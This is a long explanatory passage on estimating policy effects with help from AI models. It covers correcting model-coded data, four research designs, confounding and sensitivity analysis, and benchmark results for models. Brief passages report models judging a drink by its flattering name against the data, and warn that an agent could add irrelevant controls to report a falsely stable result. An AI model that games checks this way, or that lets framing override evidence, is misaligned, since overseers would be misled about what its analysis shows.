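The correction makes the result less precise, as it should. Without it, the model's 30% has a standard error of about 0.14 points and a 95% interval of 29.7% to 30.3%. The corrected figure also includes the uncertainty about the model's error, which people measured on only 400 notes. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, ten times as large, and its 95% interval of 23.2% to 28.8% lies entirely below the uncorrected one.

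The model still makes the estimate more precise. The 400 hand-coded notes alone would give an estimate of 26% with a standard error of 2.2 points, and matching the model-assisted standard error of 1.4 points by hand would take nearly 1,000 notes. But a model that miscoded a quarter of the notes would raise the standard error to about 2.5 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the hand-coded notes alone.

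To correct an estimated effect, the evaluator must measure the error separately in each group. In the cheerful-notes example, the first model's average error across both groups is 5 points. Subtracting 5 points from each group gives 55% and 45%, which leaves the false 10-point effect unchanged. The false effect disappears if the evaluator subtracts 10 points from the trainees and nothing from the others.

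Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on the congressional bills, which trained annotators had already coded by hand. They repeatedly drew 5,000 of the 10,000 bills, revealed the human codes for 250 of them, and compared the corrected estimates with those based on the human codes for all 10,000. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, but the corrected ones were close to unbiased for every model and prompt, and their 95% intervals contained the full-sample estimate about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 hand-coded bills alone. Results were similar when only 125 human codes were revealed.

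### When the human codes are wrong or missing

The correction moves the estimate toward what the human coders would have found, so the estimate still reflects their definition and their mistakes. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, distinguish defining a concept from applying the definition to each case. Whether a pain-clinic law counts as a mandate is a question of definition that no validation sample can settle. A model can draft ten plausible definitions in a minute, but someone who knows the policy has to choose the one that fits the official's question.

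A more ordinary problem is that coders make mistakes. An evaluator who had "corrected" STARA with the Labor Department's tables would have removed 135 right answers. Dell and Rambachan therefore recommend a small sample coded with great care over a large one coded carelessly. They find that a couple of hundred cases are often enough for a yes-or-no question and a reasonably accurate model.

The sample also has to be random. Researchers studying something rare often hand-code only the texts that contain certain keywords, but a model may err differently on the texts without them. It is better to give every text a known, nonzero chance of selection, with higher chances for promising or difficult texts, and to weight each sampled text by the inverse of its chance.

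Some evaluators skip the hand-coding and report that several models agreed. Dell and Rambachan consider this weak evidence, because models with similar designs and overlapping training data tend to make the same mistakes, and the overlap in mistakes is even greater among more capable models. If three models all misread a cheerful note as evidence that someone has a job, their agreement adds very little.

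Sometimes nobody can collect a random sample. Satellite measures of crop burning, for example, may have ground checks in one region but not in the region under study. The evaluator must then assume that some relationship between the model's flags and actual burning is the same in both regions, and the choice of assumption can change the answer. Suppose that half the fields in the checked region burned, and that the model detected 90% of the burned fields and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. In the new region it flags 30% of fields. If those error rates are the same there, the true share is (30 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 25%. If instead a flagged field has the same chance of having burned as in the checked region (90%), and so does an unflagged one (10%), the share is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%. Dell and Rambachan suggest the first assumption where the outcome physically produces the signal,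 as burning produces smoke, though a change of sensor could still alter the error rates.

They also want evaluators to publish the prompt, the model version and the model's raw answers along with the code. Companies withdraw old models, so without the saved answers an overseer may be unable to recover the data behind the estimate.

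## Choosing a research design

Once the evaluator has a table of laws and outcomes, they decide what to compare with what. Most of the credible comparisons come from four research designs. Each relies on an assumption about what would have happened without the law, which data can contradict but never fully prove.

### Randomized trials

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the program. The estimate is a difference between two averages:

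effect = average outcome of people offered the program − average outcome of people not offered it

In the fictional job program's lottery, the difference was $18,000 − $16,500 = $1,500. The design works if only chance determines who is in each group, both at the draw and when researchers measure earnings. It suits programs with more applicants than places, and programs that a government can open in some offices before others. It doesn't work for a national law that applies to everyone from the same date.

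Unequal dropout can bias the estimate even when the lottery was fair. Suppose the evaluators trace every winner but cannot find a quarter of the losers, who have moved away to jobs paying $22,000. The remaining losers earn about $14,700 on average, so the estimated effect becomes $3,300, more than twice the true effect. The first thing to check in a trial report is therefore how many people from each group are missing from the final data.

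### Difference-in-differences

Most laws reach some places and not others, and nobody draws lots. If records exist from before and after the law, the evaluator can compare changes instead of levels:

effect = (law state after − law state before) − (comparison states after − comparison states before)

Suppose a state starts requiring doctors to check its prescription database, and its yearly opioid prescriptions fall from 100 to 80 per 100 residents. Prescriptions in comparison states without the rule fall from 50 to 45. The estimated effect of the rule is (80 − 100) − (45 − 50) = −15 prescriptions per 100 residents.

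This relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the law, prescribing in the law state would have changed by the same amount as in the comparison states, which here is a fall of 5. But prescribing might instead have fallen by the same percentage everywhere, in which case the law state would have dropped by 10% to 90 without the law. The same four numbers give an effect of −15 under the first assumption and −10 under the second. The choice of assumption matters much less when the comparison states start from a level similar to the law state's, which is a good reason to pick states that do.

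If prescribing was already falling faster in the state with the law than in the comparison group before the law took effect, a larger drop there afterward may not be due to the law. Similar trends beforehand make the design more credible, but they can't rule out the effect of an addiction clinic that opened the same month the law took effect.

States also tend to adopt a law in different years, which can bias comparisons between them. Suppose the database rule cuts prescribing by 5 in its first year and by 10 from its second year on. State A adopts it in 2013 and state B in 2014. Between 2013 and 2014, prescribing falls by 5 in state B and by another 5 in state A, so a comparison of the two shows no effect even though the rule reduced prescribing in both. The standard regression, which has a separate intercept for each state and each year, includes comparisons like this one. Evaluators can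 avoid the problem by comparing each adopting state only with states that have not yet adopted the rule.

### Regression discontinuity

Some programs have an eligibility cutoff. People or firms just on either side of it should be nearly alike, so a sudden jump in the outcome at the cutoff is probably due to the program:

effect = lim (x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim (x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

X is the running variable (the score or distance that determines eligibility), and c is the cutoff. The first term is the average outcome as X approaches c from above, and the second is the average outcome as X approaches c from below.

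Cecilia Hammarlund and Martin Nordin used this design to study government support for rural grocery stores in Sweden. Suppose a store qualifies for support if the nearest other store is at least 10 kilometers away. If 70% of stores just short of 10 kilometers survive for five years, and 76% of those just beyond it do, eligibility raised survival by 6 percentage points. If only half of the eligible stores near the cutoff receive the support, the effect of receiving it is 6/0.5 = 12 points. Economists call the discontinuity sharp when every eligible store takes part and fuzzy when only some do. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Swedish study as a test case, reports that support raised survival by 15–18% in the sharp version and 16–20% in the fuzzy one.

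The design assumes continuity, meaning that without the program, average outcomes would have changed smoothly through the cutoff. An unusual cluster of stores just past 10 kilometers would be evidence against this assumption, because it suggests that owners adjusted their reported distance. So would a second subsidy that starts at the same distance, or a difference in survival at the cutoff before the program existed. Even a sound estimate applies only near the cutoff, so it provides little information about the effect on a store 40 kilometers from its neighbor.

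### Instrumental variables

A government that is thinking of building more colleges might ask how much an extra year of education raises earnings. People who stay in school longer differ from others in ability and family background, so comparing them with early leavers won't do. In 1993 David Card used the fact that some young men lived in a county with a four-year college and others did not. Living near a college makes it easier to attend one, and Card treated it as an instrument, meaning something that shifts who gets the treatment and affects the outcome only through that shift. With a yes-or-no instrument Z and treatment D, the formula is

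effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

The formula divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. If men near a college had 0.32 more years of education and log wages 0.042 higher, the formula would give 0.042/0.32, or about 0.13. Card's published estimate was 0.132, with a standard error of 0.049. That is about 14% higher wages per year of education, with a 95% interval from roughly 4% to 26%. *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, uses this estimate as a sample question for models.

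*Mining Causality* (Han, 2024) states the conditions formally. Relevance means that the treatment varies with the instrument, which the data can show. Exclusion means that Y(d, z) = Y(d), so once we fix a man's education, living near a college makes no further difference to his wages. Independence means that his potential wages are unrelated to where he lives, given the variables the evaluator controls for. Researchers can't test exclusion directly with a single instrument, so they have to argue for it.

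Even a small violation can bias the estimate substantially because the division magnifies it. If counties with colleges also have better jobs, and this alone adds 0.01 to log wages, the estimate is off by 0.01/0.32 = 0.03, almost a quarter of the total. One warning sign would be higher wages near colleges among men who left school too early for a nearby college to have influenced their schooling. The same problem can arise with rainfall, which researchers used as an instrument for war when studying war's effect on a country's progress. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) cites later work that cast doubt on this because rain can affect the outcome directly.

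Instrumental variables suit policies that affect participation without fully determining it, such as a mailed invitation, a voucher lottery in which some winners don't use their vouchers, or a new office that makes applying easier. The estimate applies only to the people whose participation the instrument changed.

### CausalReasoningBenchmark

Whether a model can recognize these designs in real data is the subject of CausalReasoningBenchmark. It has 174 questions on 139 datasets from 73 research papers, all in political science, and three causal-inference textbooks. For each question the model gets a data file, a description of the columns and a question in plain English. It must return an estimate with a standard error, and also a structured description of the design with these fields:

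- the strategy, which is one of the four designs above or adjustment for measured confounders
- the treatment and outcome variables
- the control variables
- the estimand, as a label such as "average treatment effect" or "local average treatment effect"
- the details of the design, such as the instrument, the running variable and cutoff, or the time and group variables.

A scoring program compares each field with a reference answer. For the controls, the model must list every variable in a minimal set needed for identification and none from a list of harmful variables, such as those the treatment may have changed. The specification counts as correct only if every field passes. The program scores the estimate separately.

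GPT-5.3, a model from early 2026, identified the right strategy for 81.0% of the questions and got the whole specification right for 37.9%. An earlier, 173-question version of the benchmark tested GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-5's results for each research design were as follows:

| Design (GPT-5) | Whole specification right | Right strategy | Median error in estimate | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
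| Randomized trial | 100% | 100% | 2.1% | 1 |
| Regression discontinuity | 38.6% | 93.2% | 12.1% | 44 |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | 28.2% | 76.9% | 14.3% | 39 |
| Instrumental variable | 27.3% | 86.4% | 21.5% | 22 |
| Difference-in-differences | 25.4% | 82.1% | 18.2% | 67 |
| All | 30.1% | 84.4% | 15.8% | 173 |

GPT-5 correctly identified the outcome 95.4% of the time, the details of the design 87.9% of the time, and the treatment 80.3% of the time. It did worst on the estimand label, which it got right 61.3% of the time. Its controls passed both tests in 69.9% of cases. It left out a variable that the design needed in about a fifth of the questions, and included one from the list of harmful variables in about a tenth.

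One of the questions shows how a model can miss an instrument. A mail campaign sent letters to randomly chosen households before an election in November 2007, and the question is whether voting in that election made people more likely to vote in a primary the following January. The "treatmen" column in the data file records who was sent which letter. Despite its name, this column is the instrument. The treatment is voting in November, which has its own column.

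Suppose the letters raised November turnout from 30% to 38% and January turnout from 20% to 21%. The instrument formula divides the 1-point rise in January by the 8-point rise in November, so voting in November raised the chance of voting in January by 12.5 points. A model that uses "treatmen" as the treatment reports 1 point, which is a good estimate of the effect of the letters but not of the effect of voting in November. A model that ignores the letters and compares November's voters with its nonvoters might report 50 points, mostly because some people always vote.

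### What the 37.9% means

It would be easy to read the headline as "GPT-5.3 designs a bad study 62% of the time", but the score doesn't support that.

Any all-or-nothing score falls quickly as the number of checks grows. A model that passed each of six independent checks 90% of the time would pass all six only 53% of the time. Some checks also matter more than others. GPT-5.3 mislabeled the estimand in 28 of the 44 regression-discontinuity questions. If that were the only error in all 28, not counting it would raise the overall score from 37.9% to 54%. A wrong label can leave the calculation unchanged, but it is still a real mistake in a report to a minister, who might take an effect on stores near a cutoff for an effect on every store.

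Each question also has a single reference answer, although two competent economists might well choose different controls or even different designs for the same data. GPT-5.3's estimates fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval 83.3% of the time, which suggests that many of its departures from the reference were harmless.

That figure overstates accuracy. If the reference interval for the job program ran from $300 to $2,700, an estimate of $400 would pass despite being far from the reference estimate. Both analyses use the same data, so sampling noise doesn't explain a gap that large. A bad design can also produce an estimate inside a wide interval by luck.

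The benchmark task is also easier than an official's would be. Someone has already found the data, cleaned them and kept the columns that a published study needed. A column for each candidate's margin of victory, for example, strongly suggests a regression discontinuity. The papers may also have been in the models' training data. The scoring treats the published design as correct, so a model gets no credit for pointing out that a paper's parallel-trends assumption looks doubtful.

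The 37.9% is therefore decent evidence that an early-2026 model often got some detail of a design wrong, even when given tidy data. We can't infer much from it about how often the resulting estimate would mislead anyone.

### Designing a study from a description of the policy

Officials usually start with a policy but no data file. Shi and colleagues tested a situation closer to this. They collected 744 published studies, had language-model agents extract the design of each one, and had four people with graduate training in economics and public policy check the results. In 36 cases, including the Swedish grocery study, the agents missed some statistical results and people had to fill them in.

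The main test uses 74 studies published in 2025. For each study, a model reads the policy's name, type, region, dates and aim, along with a description of the available data. It then proposes a design using one of five methods: difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity, instrumental variables, synthetic control or propensity score matching. Synthetic control builds a comparison from a weighted average of places without the policy. Propensity score matching pairs participants with nonparticipants who seemed equally likely to take part.

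Gemini 3 Pro scores the answer against the published design, out of 45 points. Choosing the right method earns 10 points, and choosing the wrong one earns none. Defining the policy variable is worth 10 points, and defining the treatment and comparison groups is worth another 10. The controls and the outcome are worth 5 points each, and the reasoning and explanation are worth 5 together. Shi and colleagues then rescale the total to run from 0 to 1.

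| Model, tested around January 2026 | Overall score | Right method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.578 | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.544 | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.539 | 54.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 47.7% |
| Always answering "difference-in-differences" | not scored | 56.8% |

Seven other models scored between 0.415 and 0.482. The last row, which is not in the paper, shows the accuracy of always answering difference-in-differences, the method used in 42 of the 74 studies. No model chose the method that accurately.

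This poor result is partly due to the reference answers. One sample study examines how "innovative human capital" affected the resilience of supply chains in 30 Chinese provinces. It has no policy with a start date, and its baseline model is a regression with an intercept for each province and each year, but the benchmark classifies it as an instrumental variables study. Such a short description often allows several defensible methods, and a model that picks one other than the reference answer gets zero for both its method and its reasoning.

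GPT-5.1 did much better on the 670 older studies, with an overall score of 0.746. Shi and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since those papers were probably in its training data. But its choice of method improved only slightly, from 49.3% to 52.9%. Most of the gain came from matching the published study's policy variable, comparison groups, controls and outcomes, details a model could have memorized.

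The researchers also built a system called STRIDES, in which several copies of a model divide the work. One proposes a theory, another picks the method, others invent a small dataset and analyze it, and a critic looks for violated assumptions. This raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. It's unclear how much it helped the model choose a method. In the main results, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 51.5%, but a separate breakdown by method implies an accuracy of 70%. In that breakdown, the most common error was labeling a difference-in-differences study as instrumental variables, which happened in 8 of 42 cases.

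A deeper problem is that the critic checks for parallel trends in data the system made up, which can't reveal how prescribing was changing in Tennessee before 2013. Shi and colleagues report three new errors in which the invented data happened to support the wrong method. An overseer should give no weight to an assumption test on simulated data.

### Real studies are harder than textbook ones

*CauSciBench*, which Acharya and colleagues presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, tests how well language models choose a method for real studies and for textbook and synthetic examples. It grades those choices with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missing a method and naming it wrongly. Averaged over four ways of prompting, GPT-5 mini scored 54 on real studies and 82 on both textbook and synthetic examples. Of the four OpenAI models with reported results on real studies,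 o3, from April 2025, scored highest at 65, and GPT-4o mini scored lowest at 18.

When the models chose the wrong design, they often chose ordinary regression, especially the smaller models. This is a problem in policy evaluation because an ordinary regression of earnings on training would reproduce the naive estimate of −$3,000 for the job program.

Two later tests also suggest that models struggle with design. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) found that giving nine models the reference design and its conventions raised the share of results they recovered from 15.0% to 51.5%. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Shen (2026) tested agents that plan their own experiments in simulated systems. Of the errors with an identified cause, Shen traced 94.4% to the experiments' design when the relationships were linear and 84.5% when they were not. This result may not carry over to laws,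 because Shen's variables have no real-world meaning and an agent can't draw on what it knows about schools or doctors.

The published scores on CausalReasoningBenchmark, InterveneBench and *CauSciBench* don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. The closest thing to a trend is that GPT-5 got 30.1% of specifications fully correct and GPT-5.3 got 37.9%, on slightly different sets of questions. Current models probably do better than either, but nobody has shown by how much.

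### Asking a model for an instrument

Models can also suggest comparisons that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Han had GPT-4 play a person making the decision under study. In one case, it played a high school student and listed 40 things that might affect the choice to attend college but would affect later earnings only through that choice. GPT-4 then kept the ones it considered unrelated to ability and school quality.

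Nine economists rated the validity of 70 of the resulting candidate instruments on a scale from 1 to 5. Across six topics, the instruments they considered most established averaged between 2.00 and 3.72, so the experts had doubts even about those. Han counts 21 candidates that seemed new and at least as valid as the established instruments on the same topic. Ten of those concerned teenage smoking, where the established instruments averaged only 2.00 and peers' academic performance scored at least that high.

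A larger comparison in the October 2026 revision used GPT-4o to propose instruments and GPT-5 to rate them. When the prompt asked directly for instruments, GPT-4o mostly proposed more familiar ones, and their validity ratings averaged about 2.8, compared with about 2.5 for role-play. Han prefers role-play because it finds more new ideas. An official evaluating a law doesn't particularly need new ideas and would do better to ask directly.

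Having a second model critique the list also seems useful. In a study of market demand, GPT-4 proposed weather as an instrument for price. The second model correctly flagged that bad weather also keeps customers at home, and GPT-4 switched to global climate patterns such as El Niño. These are less likely to keep customers at home on a given day, but they explain much less of the variation in price. A weak instrument makes the estimate imprecise and magnifies any remaining bias.

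*IV Co-Scientist* has agents propose and criticize instruments in a similar way, then measures whether the surviving ones give consistent estimates. Disagreement is worth investigating, though two valid instruments can disagree because they influence different people. Agreement is limited evidence that instruments are valid, because they can share the same bias. For example, distance to a college and the number of colleges in a county would probably give similar estimates of how much college raises wages, but both would be too high if cities, which tend to have more colleges, also pay higher wages.

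### When no design will work

Every question in CausalReasoningBenchmark and InterveneBench comes from a completed study, so a model never gets credit for answering that the effect can't be determined from the data. Officials will often face that situation. If the job program had no lottery, no cutoff and no staggered opening, and its office kept no records on applicants it turned away, the best answer might be a wide range of possible effects or a recommendation to collect different data next year.

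An agent that always finds a research design is dangerous, because a difference-in-differences table looks equally professional whether or not the comparison states make sense. Overseers may learn more from how often an agent reports that the data can't answer a question than from how often it picks the same method as a published paper.

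## Dealing with confounding

When a program has no lottery, cutoff or instrument, evaluators usually compare the people or places that got it with those that didn't, and adjust for measured differences. The adjusted estimate can still be wrong if a confounder is missing from the data. A short formula gives the size of the error.

### The omitted-variable formula

Take the rule that doctors must check the prescription database, and suppose that some states also closed down pill mills in the same year. We can write the change in a state's opioid prescriptions per 100 residents as

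Y = a + τD + γU + e

D is 1 for a state with the rule, and U is 1 for a state that closed its pill mills. The rule changes prescribing by τ and the closures change it by γ. The last term, e, stands for everything else, and we assume that it averages zero in both groups. The average change is then a + τ + γE[U | D = 1] in states with the rule and a + γE[U | D = 0] in the others. Subtracting one from the other gives

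estimate = τ + γ × (E[U | D = 1] − E[U | D = 0])

The estimate equals the true effect plus the confounder's effect on the outcome times its imbalance between the groups.

Suppose the rule cuts prescribing by 2 and the closures cut it by 10. Half of the states with the rule closed their pill mills, but only 20% of the others did, so the imbalance is 0.3. An evaluator who doesn't know about the closures will report

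−2 + (−10 × 0.3) = −5

The closures account for three-fifths of this apparent effect. If the evaluator knows which states closed their pill mills, comparing states with the same closure status brings the estimate back to −2.

Even without exact numbers, the formula can show the direction of the bias. If closures reduce prescribing and were more common where the rule applied, the estimate must exaggerate the rule's benefit. The formula also shows why a strong cause of the outcome may be harmless. A recession that hits both groups equally adds no bias because the imbalance between them is zero.

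### Which variables to adjust for

An evaluator should adjust for confounders but usually not for mediators or colliders, because adjusting for those can bias the estimate. A mediator is a variable through which the policy works, so holding it fixed removes part of the policy's effect from the estimate. A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Comparing only cases with the same value of a collider can make those two variables look related when they aren't.

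Having a job after the training program is both a mediator and a collider. Suppose a lottery decides who gets trained, and half of each group is highly motivated. All the trainees find work, but only the motivated non-trainees do. Motivated workers earn $30,000 with or without training, and the other workers earn $20,000. The trainees then average $25,000. The non-trainees average $15,000, because half of them earn nothing, so the program raises average earnings by $10,000.

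Now an agent "controls for employment" by comparing only people with jobs. The employed trainees still average $25,000, but the employed non-trainees are all motivated and average $30,000. The program appears to cut earnings by $5,000, even though the lottery was fair. Holding employment fixed hides the program's whole benefit and compares a mixed group of trainees with an unusually motivated group of non-trainees.

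It usually helps to adjust only for variables whose values were settled before the program began. One exception is an instrument, such as distance to a college. Controlling for it removes some of the unconfounded variation in who gets the treatment, which increases the bias from any remaining confounding.

The same choice comes up in Simpson's paradox, where splitting the data into groups reverses a comparison. Suppose 80% of trainees but only 20% of non-trainees have worked recently. Among people with recent work, 60% of trainees and 65% of non-trainees find jobs. Among the rest, the figures are 20% and 25%. Trainees do 5 points worse in each group, but overall 52% of them find jobs, compared with 33% of non-trainees. Splitting the data gives the better answer here because work history came before the training and influenced who enrolled. In the lottery example, splitting by later employment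 gave the worse answer. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so choosing the right comparison requires knowing what caused what.

Language models handle confounding well when they are told which variables affect which. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models invented stories that describe how the variables influence each other. Of the models' roughly 1,350 reasoning errors, only 14 involved choosing the wrong set of controls. CausalReasoningBenchmark doesn't give models this information, and GPT-5 often left out necessary controls when tested on it.

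### LaLonde's test

Robert LaLonde's 1986 study is still the best-known test of adjustment for confounding, because he could compare the adjusted estimates with the result of a real experiment. The National Supported Work program gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then helped them find jobs. Its evaluators had randomly assigned about half of the participants in their study to a control group. LaLonde kept the trainees, replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, and checked whether the standard methods of the time could reproduce the experimental result.

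In the experiment, the estimated effect of training on men's 1978 earnings was $886. When survey respondents were the comparison group, the estimates varied widely between methods and were often large and negative. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before the training, while the men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 in one and $19,000 in the other.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used the 185 trained men for whom they also had 1974 earnings, about 62% of LaLonde's group. The experimental effect for these men was $1,794. Simply comparing their earnings with those of survey respondents gave −$8,497 for the Current Population Survey (CPS) and −$15,204 for the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). When Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to compare the trainees with similar respondents, their estimates came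 close to the experimental effect.

This approach requires overlap, meaning that the comparison group contains people like each kind of trainee. The earnings of a married man with a steady job are a poor guide to what an unemployed dropout would have earned without the training. Discarding people who don't resemble the trainees reduces precision, but not in proportion to the number discarded. With 185 trainees, cutting the comparison group from 15,922 people to 185 raises the standard error of a simple difference by only about 40%, because the small number of trainees already limits precision.

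Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, ran ten estimators on these data, from simple regression to machine learning. After they trimmed the CPS data to improve overlap, the estimates centered on the experimental benchmark for the trimmed sample, $1,911. In the trimmed PSID data the estimates also resembled one another, but they were all negative, while the benchmark was $306. (The standard errors were too large to rule out chance.)

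The two researchers then estimated the program's "effect" on 1975 earnings, which training after 1975 could not have changed. Every estimator gave a large negative effect, even with the CPS data, so the trainees and the comparison men still differed in something important after adjustment for the other variables. This doesn't prove that the main CPS estimates were biased, because they also adjust for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test can't do. The average estimates from the full CPS data and the experiment nearly matched, but the estimates for different kinds of trainees suggest that this was partly luck. They ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS data and from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

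An adjustment study can pass such a test. Imbens and Xu found good support for one on Massachusetts lottery players, which had six years of earnings data from before each player's win. An agent can run ten estimators in minutes, but without evidence like that, their agreement shouldn't reassure an overseer much, because they all rely on the assumption that no confounder is missing.

### An agent repeats LaLonde's test

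In July 2026, researchers at Netflix used the same data to test their own tool, oci-agent (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026, *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*). A person writes the analysis plan, then a language model fills in a fixed template, runs established statistical code and criticizes the result.

The model might have memorized the famous published figure of $1,794, so the researchers resampled the data and renamed the columns. They also shifted the trainees' earnings to change the true effect. The model's answers moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of the shift, so it wasn't simply repeating the published figure.

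Over 20 resampled datasets, the tool's median error was 19% (about $340) with the CPS data and 52% (about $930) with the PSID data. When a model could write and run any code, its error was not reliably smaller than the effect itself. That model was apparently Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers had used for the same comparison on simulated data. It was not the strongest model available, so a newer one might need the template less.

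The tool's critic withheld approval from the PSID estimates in all but one of the 20 cases because of poor overlap. An overseer needs warnings like this, but the critic's checks for balance and overlap compare only measured variables, so a comparison with a serious hidden confounder could pass them. The 19% figure also makes the tool look better than it should, because Imbens and Xu found that adjustment recovered the experimental result unusually well in this version of the CPS data.

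Trimming can also change which people an estimate covers. In a study of a new kind of entertainment at Netflix, Sonnet 4.6 alone produced an estimate four times as large as the one it produced with oci-agent. Chou and colleagues attribute the gap to early adopters, who differ from other members. That is probably much of the reason, but oci-agent also dropped members who were very unlikely or very likely to try the new product, so the two estimates describe effects on different people.

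### Do models notice the problem themselves?

CausalPitfalls, a benchmark first released in May 2025, tested whether models could spot such problems with less help. It covers 15 pitfalls, including Simpson's paradox, biased selection and applying a result to a new population. Each pitfall has five simulated datasets and five versions of the question. The easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of points a good analysis should cover.

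Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, report results for ten models, all now old. These are five of them, as percentages of the available points:

| Model, tested in 2025 | All pitfalls, no code | All pitfalls, with code | Confounding and selection, no code | Confounding and selection, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
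| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

Running code helped the stronger models, especially with confounding, while Mistral-7B often wrote code that failed. Hints made a large difference. With code, o4-mini scored 56.7% on the easiest questions and 32.8% on the hardest. Models could also lose points for an incomplete analysis, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong conclusion. GPT-4o's grades differed from human graders' by an average of 11% of the available points, so small differences in the table mean little.

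One worrying failure suggests that an attractive name could bias a model's evaluation of a program. Du and colleagues gave models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was good for people and UltraSugar was bad for them, even when the data showed the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time.

*CausalDS*, from July 2026, tests much newer models and rewards them for declining to answer. Some of its stories contain a hidden confounder that makes the requested effect impossible to determine from the data. The table shows results from the harder of its two exams, averaged over three attempts. The percentages refer to questions with no valid answer, plus any answerable questions the model declined.

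| Model, July 2026 | Correctly declined | Answered but should have declined | Declined but could have answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.1% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3% | 48.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is impressive, and the other models' results vary widely. Across both exams, 502 of the 796 unwarranted answers came from stories built around an instrument. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while a hidden property of the soil influences both irrigation and erosion. The question concerns irrigation's average effect on erosion across all farms. The subsidy can be used to estimate at most the effect on farms whose irrigation it changed, but most models treated the two effects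 as the same. Kimi K2.6's written reasoning correctly distinguished them, but its final answer was wrong because it relied on a guess that the question came from a course with a simpler answer key.

Many economists would report the effect on the farms that responded to the subsidy, as long as they labeled it correctly. These errors therefore partly reflect confusion about which effect to estimate, rather than a failure to notice the hidden confounder. On another type of story with no valid answer, ten of the twelve models correctly declined to answer more than 92% of the time.

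The stories also make the task easier than a real evaluation, because they name the hidden variable and explain what it influences. An official's data file won't mention that the police closed the pill mills, and even Astra's near-perfect score doesn't show that a model would think of the closures unprompted.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a missing confounder would need to be to overturn a result. In the prescribing example, a confounder could explain the whole estimate of −5 if its effect times its imbalance equaled −5. A confounder with an effect of −10 would need an imbalance of 0.5, and one with an effect of −25 would need an imbalance of 0.2. The evaluator can then judge whether a confounder that strong is likely.

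Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued that a hidden trait could explain all of that difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody had found such a trait.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, turns the idea into a single number. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

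E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If trainees are 1.6 times as likely as non-trainees to have a job, the E-value is about 2.6. This means a hidden confounder could explain away the difference if it were associated with both training and employment by a risk ratio of 2.6 each. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For a risk ratio below 1, the evaluator calculates the E-value from its inverse.

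Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020) restated the omitted-variable formula in terms of explained variation, so that nobody has to guess a confounder's units. Their robustness value is

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

where f is the estimate divided by its standard error and then by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of observations). Take an estimate of $1,500 with a standard error of $600, from about 1,000 people. Then f is 0.079 and RV is 7.6%. A confounder that explained 7.6% of the remaining variation in both participation and earnings would be enough to reduce the estimate to zero. If the evaluator knows that past earnings explain 10% of each, it is easy to imagine another variable that strong.

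Emily Oster (2019) uses the way an estimate moves when the evaluator adds controls. A common approximation is

corrected = b₁ − δ × (b₀ − b₁) × (Rmax − R₁)/(R₁ − R₀)

Here b₀ and b₁ are the estimates without and with controls, and R₀ and R₁ are the shares of variation in the outcome that the two regressions explain. Rmax is the share that a regression that also included the missing variables would explain, and δ is how strongly the missing variables relate to participation, relative to the controls. Suppose the estimate falls from $3,000 to $2,000 while the explained share rises from 10% to 30%. With δ = 1 and Oster's suggested Rmax of 1.3 × 30% = 39%, the corrected estimate is $1,550. An estimate that hardly moves is reassuring only if the controls explain a good deal of the outcome, because an agent could add twenty irrelevant variables and truthfully report that the result was stable.

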